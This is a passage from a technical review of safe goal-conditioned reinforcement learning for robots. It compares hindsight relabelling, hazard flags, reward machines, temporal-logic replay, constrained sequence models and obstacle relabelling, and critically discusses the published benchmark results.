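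Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues tested the method on a cart balancing a pole and on a simulated drone. Both fail without active control, so an emergency stop would not help. The agent made at most 27 mistakes with the cart and 7 with the drone over a whole training run, and some runs had none. Ordinary HER made hundreds. These counts exclude any mistakes made while training the safety policy, which took at least 2 million simulated steps.

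With the safety policy, the cart reached about 70% of its goals, against about 98% with ordinary HER, partly because the policy blocked goals near the edge of the track. The drone's success rates were almost equal under the two methods, though they varied more between runs. Lowering the threshold at which the safety policy took over eliminated the cart's mistakes but left it able to reach far fewer goals.

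The results depended heavily on the quality of the safety policy. One of the four versions for the cart allowed no mistakes in any of its three runs, while the worst allowed more than 25. With the best settings, every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the switch had come too late. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues tried adjusting $\lambda$, here the weight on the predicted value of $h$, while training the safety policy, but found this too unstable, so they compared fixed values of 0 and 100. The cart did best with 100, and the drone made the fewest mistakes with 0, where $h$ affected only the decision to switch policies.

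### Planning a route with cost estimates

Feng and colleagues use cost to choose the route before the agent sets off. They do not describe hindsight relabelling. Their program uses the agent's estimates to pick pairs of start and goal states for practice that have a suitable distance or cost between them.

The agent first trains without a constraint, learning to estimate the number of steps between any two states and the cost of the direct path. The program then builds a graph of recorded states, removes connections that are too long or too costly, and searches for a route through the rest. A second policy, fine-tuned with a Lagrangian penalty, follows the route from one waypoint to the next. When several agents share the space, the search also plans routes that keep them from colliding.

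The experiments separate the effect of the penalty from that of the planning. On the hardest single-agent problems in four simulated indoor scenes, the unconstrained policy's average cost was between 13.4 and 16.4. Fine-tuning with the penalty lowered it to between 8.6 and 11.6, and adding the planned route lowered it further, to between 6.5 and 10.9. Success rates stayed at 98% or above for both constrained versions.

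In a simpler two-dimensional task, the penalty had no such effect. On the hardest problems, the average cost was 3.98 without it and 4.19 with it, while planning reduced the cost to 3.09. The limit was 10 in every experiment, so the penalty probably didn't help because these agents were already well within the limit and training had little need to raise $\lambda$. Planning still helped because the search removes costly connections whether or not the agent is near its limit.

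### Choosing safe places on the way

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) presents ITES, a method that divides a long task into short ones. A high-level policy sets a new subgoal every few steps, and a low-level policy earns more reward the closer it gets to that subgoal. The training loop has no hindsight relabelling step.

Gorbov and colleagues' program first learns a cost model, which predicts whether a position is safe, and rewards the high-level policy for choosing safe subgoals. This alone did not work, because the cost model scored only the end state, not the path to it. The high-level policy could choose a safe spot behind an obstacle, which the low-level policy had no easy safe route to reach. The researchers therefore added an estimate of the total cost still to come, with a $\lambda$ that rises when this estimate exceeds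 the limit.

For the low-level policy, the program predicts a few steps ahead with a learned model of the environment and checks the safety of one randomly chosen step. Checking every predicted step made training less stable. Over many updates, the random check measures the average safety of the path, so a brief entry into a hazard lowers that average only slightly.

| Task | Cost limit | ITES success | ITES cost |
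|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, C-shaped maze | 25 | 88% | 15.2 |
| Four-legged robot, W-shaped maze | 200 | 35% | 183 |
| Robot arm pushing an object | 25 | 42% | 12.8 |

All three averages are within their limits, but the limits are generous. In the W-shaped maze, the robot spent an average of 183 steps too close to a wall in episodes of at most 500. The paper also describes ITES as meeting the limit consistently across training runs, but in the C-shaped maze the average cost of 15.2 has a reported spread of ±17.3. If that is the standard deviation over the five runs, at least one of them exceeded 25.

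Several methods without subgoals had low costs in the C-shaped maze but never reached the goal. Gorbov and colleagues explain that these agents mostly stood still. This was partly due to the penalty and partly due to the distance-based reward, because the robot had to move away from the goal to get round a wall. In another task, where the agent earned a reward only on reaching the goal, a standard algorithm with a Lagrangian penalty scored 0.07, against 8.64 for ITES. Hindsight relabelling was designed to solve the problem of learning from such rare rewards, which a penalty on cost does not address.

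### Filtering, penalising and overriding

These methods use cost in three ways. They filter the recorded attempts, penalise costly steps during learning, or override the agent's actions.

| | Filtering attempts | Penalising cost | Overriding actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs to know | Which recorded attempts were unsafe | The cost of each step, and a limit or a value for $\lambda$ | The risk of the next action, and a way back to safety |
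| What data it discards | Rejected attempts, including their clean parts | None | None, but the agent may never visit places near a hazard |
| How it fails | The check misses a violation, or too few attempts remain | The agent accepts the cost, or stops moving | It takes over too late, or blocks goals that are safe |

The best choice depends partly on how the agent learns. A penalty on the reward has no effect on plain copying, so a copying policy needs filtered data or an override.

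Filtering can backfire for a value-learning agent. Suppose nine recorded attempts out of ten went through the hazard to A, and the program removes them. The data then contain no example of stepping into the hazard, so the Q-function's estimate for that step depends on nearby cells. It may well treat the hazard as an ordinary cell on a shorter route. If the program had kept the nine attempts and applied a penalty, the agent would have learned from them that entering the hazard is penalised.

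Overriding works with either kind of agent. Filtering and penalising need cost information only during training, but a policy that depends on an override needs a reliable risk estimate at every step after the robot is deployed, including in places that the training data did not cover.

RbSL combines a check on each attempt's last state, a reshaped cost and a recovery policy, but all three can miss the same violation. If a recorded attempt enters the unsafe area for one step and then reaches its goal, it passes the check. The reshaped cost then removes the violation from the data used to train the cost estimate. The estimate may therefore stay low when the robot is about to repeat the move, and the recovery policy would not take over.

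## The case for recording the path in the label

A check on the last state misses a single step inside a hazard because the last state contains no record of it. A designer can add that record to the state. Final-state relabelling can then stay as it is, because the last state shows whether the path avoided the hazard.

### One extra bit

The program adds a flag $m_t$ to the state, starts it at 0, and updates it after every step using $h$, which is 1 for a step into the hazard:

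$$m_{t+1} = \max\big(m_t,\ h(s_t, a_t)\big).$$

Once the flag is 1, it stays at 1 until the episode ends. The achieved-goal map has to include the flag too, so it becomes $\varphi^{+}(s, m) = (\varphi(s), m)$. If the designer added the flag only to the state, the labels would not change, because $\varphi$ would discard the flag.

In the grid, the short route now ends in (A, 1) and the safe route in (A, 0). Relabelling still counts both attempts as successes, but at different goals. The attempt through the hazard succeeds only at (A, 1), "reach A after entering the hazard", which nobody requests. Someone who wants to avoid the hazard asks for (A, 0).

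Recording the path in the label helps a policy that learns by copying, which a penalty on the reward cannot help. Plain copying of the ten attempts from the same fork took the hazardous route 90% of the time. With the flag, the one clean attempt is the only example for (A, 0), so a policy that fits the data takes the safe route every time when given that label. But it then has only one example of the whole route to learn from, instead of ten.

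For a value-learning agent, entering the hazard makes (A, 0) unreachable, so the agent receives −1 for every remaining step. In a 50-step episode, the short route scores −50 and the safe route −8. The designer doesn't need to choose a penalty or tune $\lambda$. But the agent will accept any detour that fits into the episode, which is too cautious if the hazard is mild.

If the agent enters the hazard by accident, no action can satisfy the request any longer, so all actions score the same. Someone who still wants the agent to reach A has to change the request to (A, 1). The bad attempts then become useful because they show how to reach A after a violation.

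Many steps in a bad attempt are fine in themselves. In the earlier example, an arm hits a glass on step 30 of 50. Substitute goals taken from the first 29 steps have a flag of 0, so that part counts as clean. The last 20 steps start and end with a flag of 1, so they train the agent only for requests that permit a violation, even if they show a good way to finish the push. The program can recover these steps by treating the flag as 0 at the start of step 31.

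### Monitors with finite memory

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of pretence for a much wider class of tasks. A reward machine is a small set of states and transitions that runs alongside the environment and determines the reward. A labelling function $L(s, a, s')$ reports which events occurred on each step, such as "picked up coffee". The machine then moves from its current state $u$ to a new one, $u' = \delta_u(u, L(s, a, s'))$.

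In the running example, an agent must deliver coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations, which would break them. The machine starts in $u_0$ and moves to $u_1$ when the agent picks up the coffee. Reaching the office from $u_1$ ends the episode with a reward of 1. Breaking a decoration in any state ends the episode with no reward.

The reward in this task depends on the past, since arriving at the office is worth 1 with coffee and nothing without it. If we treat the pair $(s, u)$ as the state, the reward no longer depends on anything earlier, and any standard algorithm can learn a policy $\pi(a \mid s, u)$. The hazard flag is a reward machine with two states and one event.

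A finite-state machine can check more than whether something ever happened. It can check order, for example that a kitchen robot never touches salad after raw meat unless it has washed its gripper in between. It can also count up to a fixed limit. A rule that allows at most three bumps needs five states, one for each count from zero to three and one for more than three. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a reward machine cannot count without limit. It therefore cannot keep a running total of energy, though a designer could divide the total into a few bands.

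Someone still has to write the labelling function, or a program has to learn it. A monitor also cannot record an event that the sensors miss.

#### Pretending to be elsewhere in the task

To learn faster, Toro Icarte and colleagues reuse each step for every state of the machine. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in $s'$. For each machine state $\bar{u}$, the program stores

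$$\big(s,\ \bar{u},\ a,\ \bar{r},\ s',\ \bar{u}'\big), \qquad \bar{u}' = \delta_u\big(\bar{u}, L(s, a, s')\big),$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the reward that the machine would have given in $\bar{u}$. An agent that wanders into the office without coffee thereby also learns how to get to the office for when it has some. Toro Icarte and colleagues call these records counterfactual experiences.

HER changes the goal in the record and this method changes the memory. Both changes are legitimate because the environment responds to the action, not to the part of the record that the program rewrites. For the hazard flag, the method stores each step twice, once with a starting flag of 0 and once with a starting flag of 1. The last 20 steps of the arm's attempt then also help teach the network to finish cleanly. They do this imperfectly if the state includes the glass, because the push was recorded with a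 broken glass on the floor and the network has to generalise to an intact one on the table.

HER's substitute goal depends on luck, whereas counterfactual experience covers every machine state whatever happened. Each step it rewrites therefore still occurs with its true probability. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this to prove that Q-learning with a table of values converges to the best policy, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The guarantee no longer holds if the program also substitutes goals in hindsight.

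Another method splits the task into separate skills, one for each arrow in the diagram, and leaves out skills that lead to bad endings, such as breaking a decoration. Each skill learns to complete its own stage as fast as possible, which can make the whole path worse. In the office, the coffee skill goes to the nearest coffee machine even when a farther one would make the full delivery shorter. The agent's position in the diagram records which stage it has finished, but within a stage the skill still favours the quickest way to the end of that stage.

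### Rules written in temporal logic

A designer may find it easier to write a rule than to draw a machine. Linear temporal logic is a language for rules about sequences, with operators such as $F$ for "eventually" and $G$ for "always". The grid task becomes

$$F\,\text{at A} \ \wedge\ G\,\neg\,\text{hazard},$$

which means "eventually be at A, and never be in the hazard". Software can translate such a formula into an automaton, a machine much like Toro Icarte's. For a rule that forbids something, the automaton has a sink, a state that it enters on a violation and can never leave. The sink does the same job as a flag of 1.

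*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) extends counterfactual replay to rules of this kind, including tasks that never end. In one test, a point has to shuttle between a yellow and a red zone forever without touching a blue one. Without the replay, the point must complete a full cycle before it earns any reward, but the replay lets it practise going to red as though it had already visited yellow. The program also stores a copy of every step as though the automaton were already in the sink. These copies never earn a reward, so the agent learns for every position that a violation ends its chances of earning one.

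#### Why they changed the discount

The usual discount can make an agent gamble with the rule. Voloshin and colleagues describe a choice between two actions. Action A always leads to a loop that satisfies the rule and earns a reward of 1 on every second step. Action B leads to a loop that earns 1 on every step, but it works only with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise falls into the sink. With $\gamma = 0.98$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the values are

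$$\text{A}: \frac{1}{1 - 0.98^2} \approx 25, \qquad \text{B}: \frac{0.6}{1 - 0.98} = 30.$$

The agent picks B and breaks the rule 40% of the time, although A would never break it.

Their remedy, eventual discounting, applies the discount only when the automaton is in a rewarded state, so time spent waiting doesn't reduce the return. A is then worth $1/(1 - 0.98) = 50$ and B is still worth 30. This removes the preference for speed that made hazardous shortcuts attractive in weighted copying. It also removes the penalty for detours, so a path that reaches A in 20 moves scores the same as one that takes 8.

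Voloshin and colleagues prove a limit on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the highest possible chance of satisfying the rule:

$$\text{shortfall} \ \le\ 2 \log\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\right) O,$$

where $O$ is the largest average number of rewarded visits, over all policies, that an attempt makes before it goes wrong. If $O$ is 5, the shortfall is at most 20 percentage points with $\gamma = 0.98$ and 1 point with $\gamma = 0.999$. The guarantee is weak when a policy can complete the cycle hundreds of times before it touches the blue zone, because for a long time such a policy looks just like a perfect one.

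Voloshin and colleagues compared learning with and without the replay on a small Minecraft-like grid, a Pacman game with a ghost that usually gives chase, the coloured zones, and a simple driving simulator. The replay sped up learning in all of them except the driving simulator. The evidence on safety is weaker. Calculating how often a policy satisfies a rule is an open problem outside small discrete worlds, so they judged the final behaviour mostly by looking at sample paths.

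### What the extra memory costs

Each independent yes/no record doubles the number of possible memory values, so ten rules with one record each give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. Counterfactual replay over all of them would turn a 50-step attempt into 51,200 stored steps, though a program could keep a random sample instead.

The designer can often use one flag for all ten rules, which is enough if any violation spoils the attempt. Separate flags are necessary only when requests differ, for instance when one household forbids the robot to enter the bedroom and another doesn't mind.

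A neural network may also fail to distinguish the two flag values. The inputs for (A, 0) and (A, 1) differ in only one number, and the right action is the same for most steps. If the network learns to ignore that number, then given (A, 0) it will follow the route generally taken to A in the data, which in the ten attempts is the hazardous one.

It is unclear how often this happens. The closest evidence comes from Toro Icarte and colleagues, who compared one network that takes the machine state as an input with a separate network for each machine state. The shared network did slightly better in their tests, even though separate networks cannot confuse the states, which suggests that confusion was not a serious problem there. But the machine state in their tasks affects far more decisions than a hazard flag does. It often determines where the agent should go next, so a network that ignored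 it would do badly straight away.

### Choosing the forbidden regions afterwards

A flag refers to a hazard that the designer has already defined. Li and Zitnik instead let the user describe the hazard in the request by naming regions to avoid along with the goal. Like related methods, their model, RADT (Reach-Avoid Decision Transformer), treats control as sequence prediction. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, reads the task description and the attempt so far, then predicts the next action.

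The description has the form

$$(z,\ b_1, \ldots, b_n,\ g),$$

with markers between the parts. Here $g$ is the goal, each $b_j$ is an avoid-region, and $z$ is 1 if the whole attempt stays outside every region and 0 if it enters any of them. By default a region is a box, given by a lower and an upper bound on each coordinate of the state.

Li and Zitnik train the model on random movements, relabelled in two passes:

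1. The program takes the last state of a recorded attempt as the goal. It places boxes of random position and size, checks whether the attempt entered any of them, and sets $z$ accordingly.
2. It copies the attempt, with the same states and actions, and keeps drawing new boxes until $z$ comes out the other way.

Every attempt is therefore in the data once with each label. In use, the program always sets $z$ to 1.

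The pairing keeps the model from reading the label as a sign of something else, such as the length of the attempt. A long attempt is more likely to cross a random box than a short one, so if each attempt were labelled only once, the model could learn that $z = 1$ means "make a short movement". With both copies in the data, each attempt appears once with each label, and only the position of the boxes explains why the labels differ.

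When Li and Zitnik removed the label, a robot arm spent about 63% of its steps inside the forbidden box, compared with 5% with the label. Training on only the clean copies, without the label, was hardly better, at 61%.

#### Where the boxes go

Avoiding a box in a far corner is easy, so it teaches the model little. For the robot arm, Li and Zitnik find places where the recorded path bends and put the box inside the bend, which makes the path look like a deliberate detour. Generalized Hindsight produces the same arrangement by ranking tasks. In mazes, the program places regions only where the agent can go, so the model doesn't confuse a region to avoid with a wall.

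During training, the model must also predict at each step whether the current state is inside a listed region. A network may not use the inputs it is given, and Li and Zitnik found that they had to strengthen their network's attention to the task description. The arm then reached its goal more often, but its avoidance did not change.

#### What the label leaves out

The label $z$ records only whether the attempt avoided every listed region. An attempt that clips the corner of a region for one step gets the same 0 as one that stays inside for a hundred steps. With several regions, the label also doesn't show which one the attempt entered. It cannot express rules about order, such as the one about raw meat and salad, because a region is forbidden for the whole attempt or not at all.

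A region must also be part of the state space, which can include more than position. If the state includes velocity, a box can forbid moving faster than a certain speed near a shelf. But no box can describe the total energy used, or a collision between the arm's elbow and a lamp that isn't in the state.

The label also records only what happened, not how likely it was. Suppose 90 of 100 attempts pass close to a region and half of those enter it by chance, while the other 10 go wide and never enter. Of the 55 attempts that stay out and so get a label of 1 for that region, 45 pass close. A policy that reproduces these proportions will pass close 82% of the time when asked to avoid the region, and will enter it on about 41% of its attempts. A hazard flag has the same weakness if the policy simply copies the proportions in its data.

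RADT also predicts a single action by minimising squared error. If some attempts avoid a region by passing it on one side and others by passing it on the other, RADT can average them and head straight for the region. Its input includes its own recent movements, so the problem should ease once it has begun to turn.

### Labelling attempts with the cost they incurred

A number can record the degree of harm that a yes/no label leaves out. The Constrained Decision Transformer of 2023 was an early sequence model built on this idea. Methods of this kind label each step with two totals, the reward and the cost that the attempt went on to collect. The second is the cost-to-go:

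$$\hat{C}_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} c_k.$$

The model learns to predict the recorded action from the state and the two totals. To use the model, someone requests a high reward and a low cost, and the program subtracts what the agent has already collected as the episode proceeds. This is hindsight relabelling with a property of the path as the goal, so every attempt becomes a correct example of how to behave at the cost it incurred.

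In the grid, the short route gets the label "reward −4, cost 1" and the safe route gets "reward −8, cost 0". A request for −8 and 0 matches the safe route, but a user who doesn't know what is possible may ask for −4 and 0, which no attempt achieved. The model can match the reward by going through the hazard or match the cost by going around it, and the labels alone don't determine which takes priority. The Constrained Decision Transformer therefore adds training examples that pair such impossible requests with safe attempts, so that the cost takes priority.

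#### A limit is not a target

In *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) object that these models treat the requested total reward and the limit on total cost alike. The requested reward is a target that the agent may miss a little in either direction, whereas any cost below the limit is acceptable.

Suppose the cost limit is 10 and the data contain attempts with total costs of 0, 4, 10 and 12. All but the last are acceptable. A model asked for a cost of 10 will mostly imitate the attempts with costs of about 10, and a small error then takes it over the limit. It also learns little from the two lower-cost attempts, even if one of them earned more reward. Asking for 0 instead leaves a margin but confines the model to the few attempts with zero cost. Su and colleagues report that treating the totals alike makes constraint satisfaction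 unreliable, especially when the costs differ from those in the training data.

Su and colleagues' method, Boundary-to-Region, fixes a safety budget and redefines the cost-to-go as a boundary under that budget, so that all attempts within it share the same distribution of cost labels. Their reward labels still differ. In the example, a request for the budget of 10 would then draw on the attempts that cost 0, 4 and 10 together, and the requested reward would determine the selection among them. Su and colleagues also change how the network encodes the order of its inputs, which they say improves exploration within the safe region.

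The method met its constraints in 35 of 38 tasks and earned more reward than the methods it was compared with. It loses some of the detail that made a numerical label attractive, because the label no longer distinguishes an attempt that used none of the budget from one that used all of it. This suits a legal limit on emissions better than it suits a rule that less damage is always preferable.

#### Joining the clean parts of different attempts

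Labels on whole attempts also miss safe routes that are split across attempts. Suppose one attempt reaches the middle of a building without crossing a hazard, then crosses one on the way to A. Another crosses a hazard at the start, reaches the same middle point, and continues to A without crossing any more. The first half of one and the second half of the other make a hazard-free route, but neither attempt has a total cost of 0, so the model has no complete example to imitate.

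Liu et al. (2026), in *GAS*, identify this inability to join good steps from different attempts as one of two main problems with such models. The other is the mismatch when people request an incompatible reward and cost. *GAS* relabels individual steps instead of whole attempts, so the program can assemble good trajectories from mediocre ones. It also trains functions to estimate the best reward and cost achievable from the data, and uses these estimates in place of hand-picked numbers. Liu et al. report a better balance between reward and cost than existing methods achieved.

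A value-learning agent with a hazard flag needs only counterfactual replay to make the same join. The second half of the second attempt was recorded with a flag of 1. Counterfactual replay adds a copy with a flag of 0, which connects to the clean first half of the other attempt, and value propagates back across the join through the Q-function.

### Placing obstacles around a finished motion

The most physical version of the idea keeps the goal and relabels the surroundings. *SWAP* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2026) uses it to teach a humanoid robot to duck, twist and sidestep past obstacles. Its labels cover the robot's whole body, including the elbow, which a check on the gripper's position would miss.

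The first step is to train a controller that keeps the robot balanced while it follows commands for its base and upper body. This controller has no information about obstacles.

1. It makes the simulated robot carry out random commands, with the upper-body movements taken from a dataset of human motion.
2. It computes the swept volume, which is all the space that any part of the body occupied during the motion:

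$$\mathcal{S} = \bigcup_{t=0}^{T} \mathcal{R}(\mathbf{q}_t),$$

where $\mathcal{R}(\mathbf{q}_t)$ is the space that the body fills when its joints are in position $\mathbf{q}_t$.

3. It places obstacles only outside $\mathcal{S}$. The motion is then free of collisions by construction.
4. It replays the motion and calculates what the robot's laser scanner would have measured with those obstacles present.

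A motion in which the robot bent down for no reason becomes an example of how to pass under a bar. The program uses the motion the robot carried out, not the one it was told to make, so errors in following the command do not make the label wrong. Removing some of the obstacles keeps the motion safe and yields more examples. Yi and colleagues obtained 78,900 pairs of sensor readings and motions from 2,356 recorded motions.

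The new surroundings are as legitimate as a new goal, because the robot would have moved the same way if the obstacles had been there. The controller does not react to obstacles, and the robot's path touches none of them.

The program also makes unsafe examples by putting obstacles inside the swept volume. These records are partly fictional, because a real obstacle would have stopped the robot or knocked it over before it finished the motion. Yi and colleagues use them only to train a scoring function that predicts collisions, not the policy that proposes motions. For that purpose, only the collision has to be real.

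In use, the policy generates 32 short motions at a time, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score. The policy is a diffusion model, which produces varied samples by removing noise step by step. Its samples can include passing on the left and passing on the right as separate options, which avoids the averaging that squared error causes.

#### What the tests and ablations found

Yi and colleagues tested the system in simulation with and without the scoring function. An attempt succeeded if the robot reached the goal without falling or colliding with anything. The collision figure is the share of an obstacle wall's 180 cubes that the robot touched, not the share of attempts with a collision.

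| Task | Success without scoring | Success with scoring | Cubes touched without scoring | Cubes touched with scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking sideways through a gap | 72.5% | 88.4% | 12.3% | 2.2% |
| Ducking under a bar | 68.3% | 85.7% | 16.8% | 2.5% |
| Lifting an arm to pass | 74.1% | 91.2% | 10.5% | 1.3% |
| Dodging a fast ball | 65.8% | 82.6% | – | – |
| Dodging a slow obstacle | 81.2% | 93.4% | – | – |

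Safe examples alone therefore produced a policy that usually succeeded, and the scoring function, which also learns from unsafe examples, removed most of the remaining contact. In RADT, by contrast, clean examples without the label were of little use. The obstacles may explain part of the difference, because SWAP builds a wall with a gap where the robot passed, and the shape of the gap indicates which motion fits. The single box in RADT, which a random path happened to miss, is a much weaker clue to the right motion.

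On a physical robot, the system succeeded in 18 of 25 trials. Yi and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to poses in which the body blocked the scanner and to differences between the simulated and real robot in fast movements.

In their ablations, which varied the amount and mix of relabelled data, the success rate rose with more recorded motions and with more obstacle arrangements per motion. With the scoring function, the benefit of adding arrangements levelled off at about 50 per motion, which suggests that good scoring partly makes up for a smaller dataset.

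Results were best when 10% of the examples were unsafe. A 50% share lowered the success rate when there were many arrangements per motion, and Yi and colleagues say the robot became too conservative. The unsafe examples train only the scoring function, so the excess caution presumably came from how it ranked the proposals. RADT uses equal numbers of clean and violating copies without apparent harm, but its policy receives a label that distinguishes them.

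The test arrangements of obstacles were new, but each overlapped by 84% to 90% with the closest one in training. Yi and colleagues do not claim that the robot could handle a furnished room. They also did not train a version that replaces the hindsight labels with a collision penalty, so their experiments do not show which works better for the same amount of simulation.

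## Does ignoring the path produce unsafe behaviour in experiments?

Ignoring the path produced unsafe behaviour in the clearest test so far. A simulated arm trained with WGCSL, the weighted copying method of Yang and colleagues, reached all of its goals but spent 46% of its steps inside a box that it could pass through but should have avoided. In a separate test with a solid obstacle, WGCSL reached fewer of its goals than a method that used cost information.

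These results come from two benchmarks that compare several of the approaches on the same tasks. Cao and colleagues used solid obstacles, and Li and Zitnik used regions that the agent can enter freely. The methods rank differently on the two benchmarks, and each team found its own method the best overall.

### Solid obstacles

Cao and colleagues simulated a robot arm on four tasks: moving its gripper to a point, pushing an object, sliding one, and picking one up and placing it. Each task had an obstacle in a random position. The limit was an average of 1.5 steps per episode in the unsafe area around the obstacle.

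The experiments compared five methods trained on datasets of two million recorded steps. GCSL and WGCSL copy actions from attempts with relabelled goals, and GoFAR is another offline goal-reaching method without a cost term. AM-Lag penalises cost, and RbSL, the paper's proposed method, switches to a recovery policy when the estimated cost is high. The recorded attempts came from a random policy, an expert trained online with HER, or a mixture of the two. The expert's share ranged from 100% down to 10% on three of the tasks, and was 10% or zero on the reaching task. There were 14 combinations of task and data, with five training runs for each.

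On average, RbSL reached 72.6% of its goals at a cost of 1.22. The other four methods averaged between 41.6% and 64.9%, with costs between 2.05 and 6.39. All four exceeded the limit, including AM-Lag, the only one of them that used the cost.

RbSL also exceeded the limit in 5 of the 14 combinations, all with at least 80% random data. Its highest cost was 2.52, on pick-and-place with 90% random data. On sliding, its success rate fell from 55.6% with expert data to 24.3% with 90% random data, and GoFAR did better overall. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the recovery policy, which has trouble with complex tasks that are less safety-critical.

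A low cost can also mean that the agent did very little. On the sliding task with 90% random data, one baseline had a cost of 0.85, well within the limit, but reached only 2% of its goals.

In a separate pushing experiment, Cao and colleagues compared WGCSL and RbSL directly, training both in a simulation of the Panda, a commercial robot arm. WGCSL reached 78.3% of its goals with a cost of 1.493, and RbSL reached 96.7% with a cost of 0.978. If the limit of 1.5 applied here too, WGCSL was just within it. They then moved RbSL to a physical Panda without further training, and present an example run and a video, but no success rate.

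Besides using a recovery policy, RbSL filters attempts by their last state and favours actions with a high estimated value. The paper does not test these parts separately, so we can't tell how much of RbSL's advantage over WGCSL comes from the recovery policy.

### A box the arm can pass through

Li and Zitnik changed the reaching task so that the arm could move straight through the box. They trained on two million steps of random movement and compared WGCSL, RbSL and AM-Lag with their own method, RADT, which takes the goal and the regions to avoid as input. They measured safety by mean normalised cost, the average share of an attempt's steps spent inside a region to avoid.

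Each cell below gives the mean normalised cost, followed by the success rate.

| Box width | WGCSL | RbSL | AM-Lag | RADT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 46.2% / 100% | 36.2% / 99.4% | 1.1% / 95.0% | 4.9% / 98.9% |
| 0.18 | 51.3% / 99.4% | 48.4% / 100% | 11.0% / 95.0% | 10.7% / 97.8% |
| 0.20 | 58.8% / 100% | 57.1% / 100% | 25.5% / 95.5% | 16.4% / 98.3% |
| 0.22 | 69.9% / 99.4% | 64.0% / 99.0% | 38.7% / 94.4% | 24.7% / 98.9% |
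| 0.24 | 72.9% / 98.9% | 70.1% / 100% | 45.7% / 96.4% | 40.9% / 100% |

Each method had three training runs with 60 test episodes each, so a 99.4% success rate means one miss in 180 attempts. Judged only by success rate, WGCSL ranks first or close to first at every width.

AM-Lag almost never entered the box at a width of 0.16, but it missed about nine goals in 180 as a result. Li and Zitnik describe RADT's cost at this width as comparable to AM-Lag's, but it was more than four times as high.

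RADT did better with larger boxes. The team trained it on boxes up to 0.16 wide and tested it on larger ones without retraining, but retrained the other methods for every width. At 0.20, RADT's cost was 36% lower than AM-Lag's. At 0.24, however, it spent two-fifths of its steps inside the box. A bigger box leaves less room to go round, so some of the increase in time spent inside may be unavoidable.

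#### Did WGCSL train on the cost?

The paper's main text says that WGCSL does not explicitly account for avoid-regions, but later lists it among the methods trained with the cost function.

The appendix makes the first description more likely. All three baselines received the box's position as part of the state, but the appendix mentions only AM-Lag and RbSL when it explains what is learned from the cost function. The WGCSL objective that Yang and colleagues published has no cost term. WGCSL therefore probably had the box's position as an input but no training signal for avoiding the box.

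The box's position alone would not have helped. The recorded movements were random and the box did not obstruct them, so its position carried no information about which action led to the goal. The position of a solid box would carry that information, because an action that works in open space fails when the box is in the way.

### Mazes with several regions to avoid

Li and Zitnik also tested a point moving through a U-shaped maze with circular avoid-regions. The point could cross these regions but not the walls. The table again gives mean normalised cost, followed by success.

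| Avoid-regions | WGCSL | RbSL | AM-Lag | RADT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% / 82.0% | 2.3% / 80.9% | 2.5% / 89.3% | 1.5% / 92.8% |
| 3 | 6.9% / 84.2% | 5.9% / 17.5% | 4.5% / 64.5% | 4.5% / 86.8% |
| 4 | 9.6% / 85.2% | 7.6% / 76.8% | 7.5% / 73.8% | 7.0% / 86.5% |
| 5 | 10.3% / 80.7% | 9.6% / 5.3% | 10.1% / 76.0% | 8.8% / 85.3% |
| 6 | 12.4% / 90.0% | 11.4% / 75.5% | 11.3% / 73.8% | 10.4% / 84.3% |
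| 7 | 14.5% / 82.5% | 24.2% / 0.2% | 12.7% / 77.7% | 12.7% / 83.2% |

WGCSL had the highest cost in every row but the last, though by a much smaller margin than with the arm. With seven regions, it spent 14.5% of its steps inside them, against 12.7% for the two best methods. The margin is probably smaller because of the walls. An arm in open space can go round a box on any side, but in a corridor every method has to take much the same route, so information about the regions makes less difference.

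RADT's advantage over AM-Lag was mainly in reaching goals. In two harder mazes with dead ends, the two methods were about equally good at staying out of the regions they were meant to avoid in most settings, but RADT's rate of reaching goals was 4 to 15 percentage points higher. RADT had trained with at most three such regions, and its avoidance eventually got worse as more were added. With 20 regions in the U-shaped maze, it spent 29.3% of its steps inside them, compared with 24.4% for a retrained AM-Lag.

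### Reprogramming a simulated cell

In a simulation of heart-cell development, Li and Zitnik ran the same trained model with and without a state to avoid. Comparing different methods would have left it unclear which of their many differences mattered.

The simulated cell has 15 genes, each on or off, which gives 32,768 possible states. An action flips one gene, and the model then updates ten randomly chosen genes using rules for how genes influence each other. The same action can therefore lead to different states. The goal is a stable state called the first heart field.

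The team ran RADT 200 times without a state to avoid and noted which intermediate state it visited most often. They then ran it another 200 times with that state named in the request. It reached the goal in every run, with three different outcomes depending on where the cell started:

- From one starting state, every run had passed through the same intermediate state. Once the request named that state, RADT avoided it every time by taking a longer route.
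- From another, the cell often drifted into the named state by chance. RADT visited it less often but could not rule it out.
- In the third case the state to avoid was the starting state itself. RADT left it after three steps instead of five.

The first case shows the problem most clearly in either benchmark. The model was already perfect when judged by its end state, but it took the available safer route only when the request included what to avoid.

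This was a case study with one goal. Li and Zitnik chose the states to avoid because the model visited them often, not because they were dangerous to a real cell. They also tested simple adaptations of AM-Lag and RbSL, which often failed to reach the goal, but they acknowledge that these versions do not represent the original methods fairly.

### Why RbSL did worse in the second benchmark

RbSL had the lowest average cost in its own benchmark, but in the second benchmark it spent more than a third of its steps inside the smallest box. Li and Zitnik attribute the difference to the obstacles. An arm that heads straight for a solid obstacle gets stuck and misses its goal, so an end state at the goal means the arm went round. If the arm can pass through the obstacle, the same straight path reaches the goal and counts as a success.

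Passable boxes also change the data for the recovery policy, which learns from attempts that entered the unsafe area and still reached the goal. With a solid obstacle, those attempts brushed past it and continued around, so they show how to get out of danger. If the box is passable, the policy also learns from attempts that went through it.

The results for solid obstacles don't fit the explanation perfectly. On Cao and colleagues' reaching task with only random data, one baseline reached 99% of its goals at an average cost of 6.3. So even when the obstacle is solid, reaching the goal is little evidence that the arm stayed out of the unsafe margin around it.

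#### Random data

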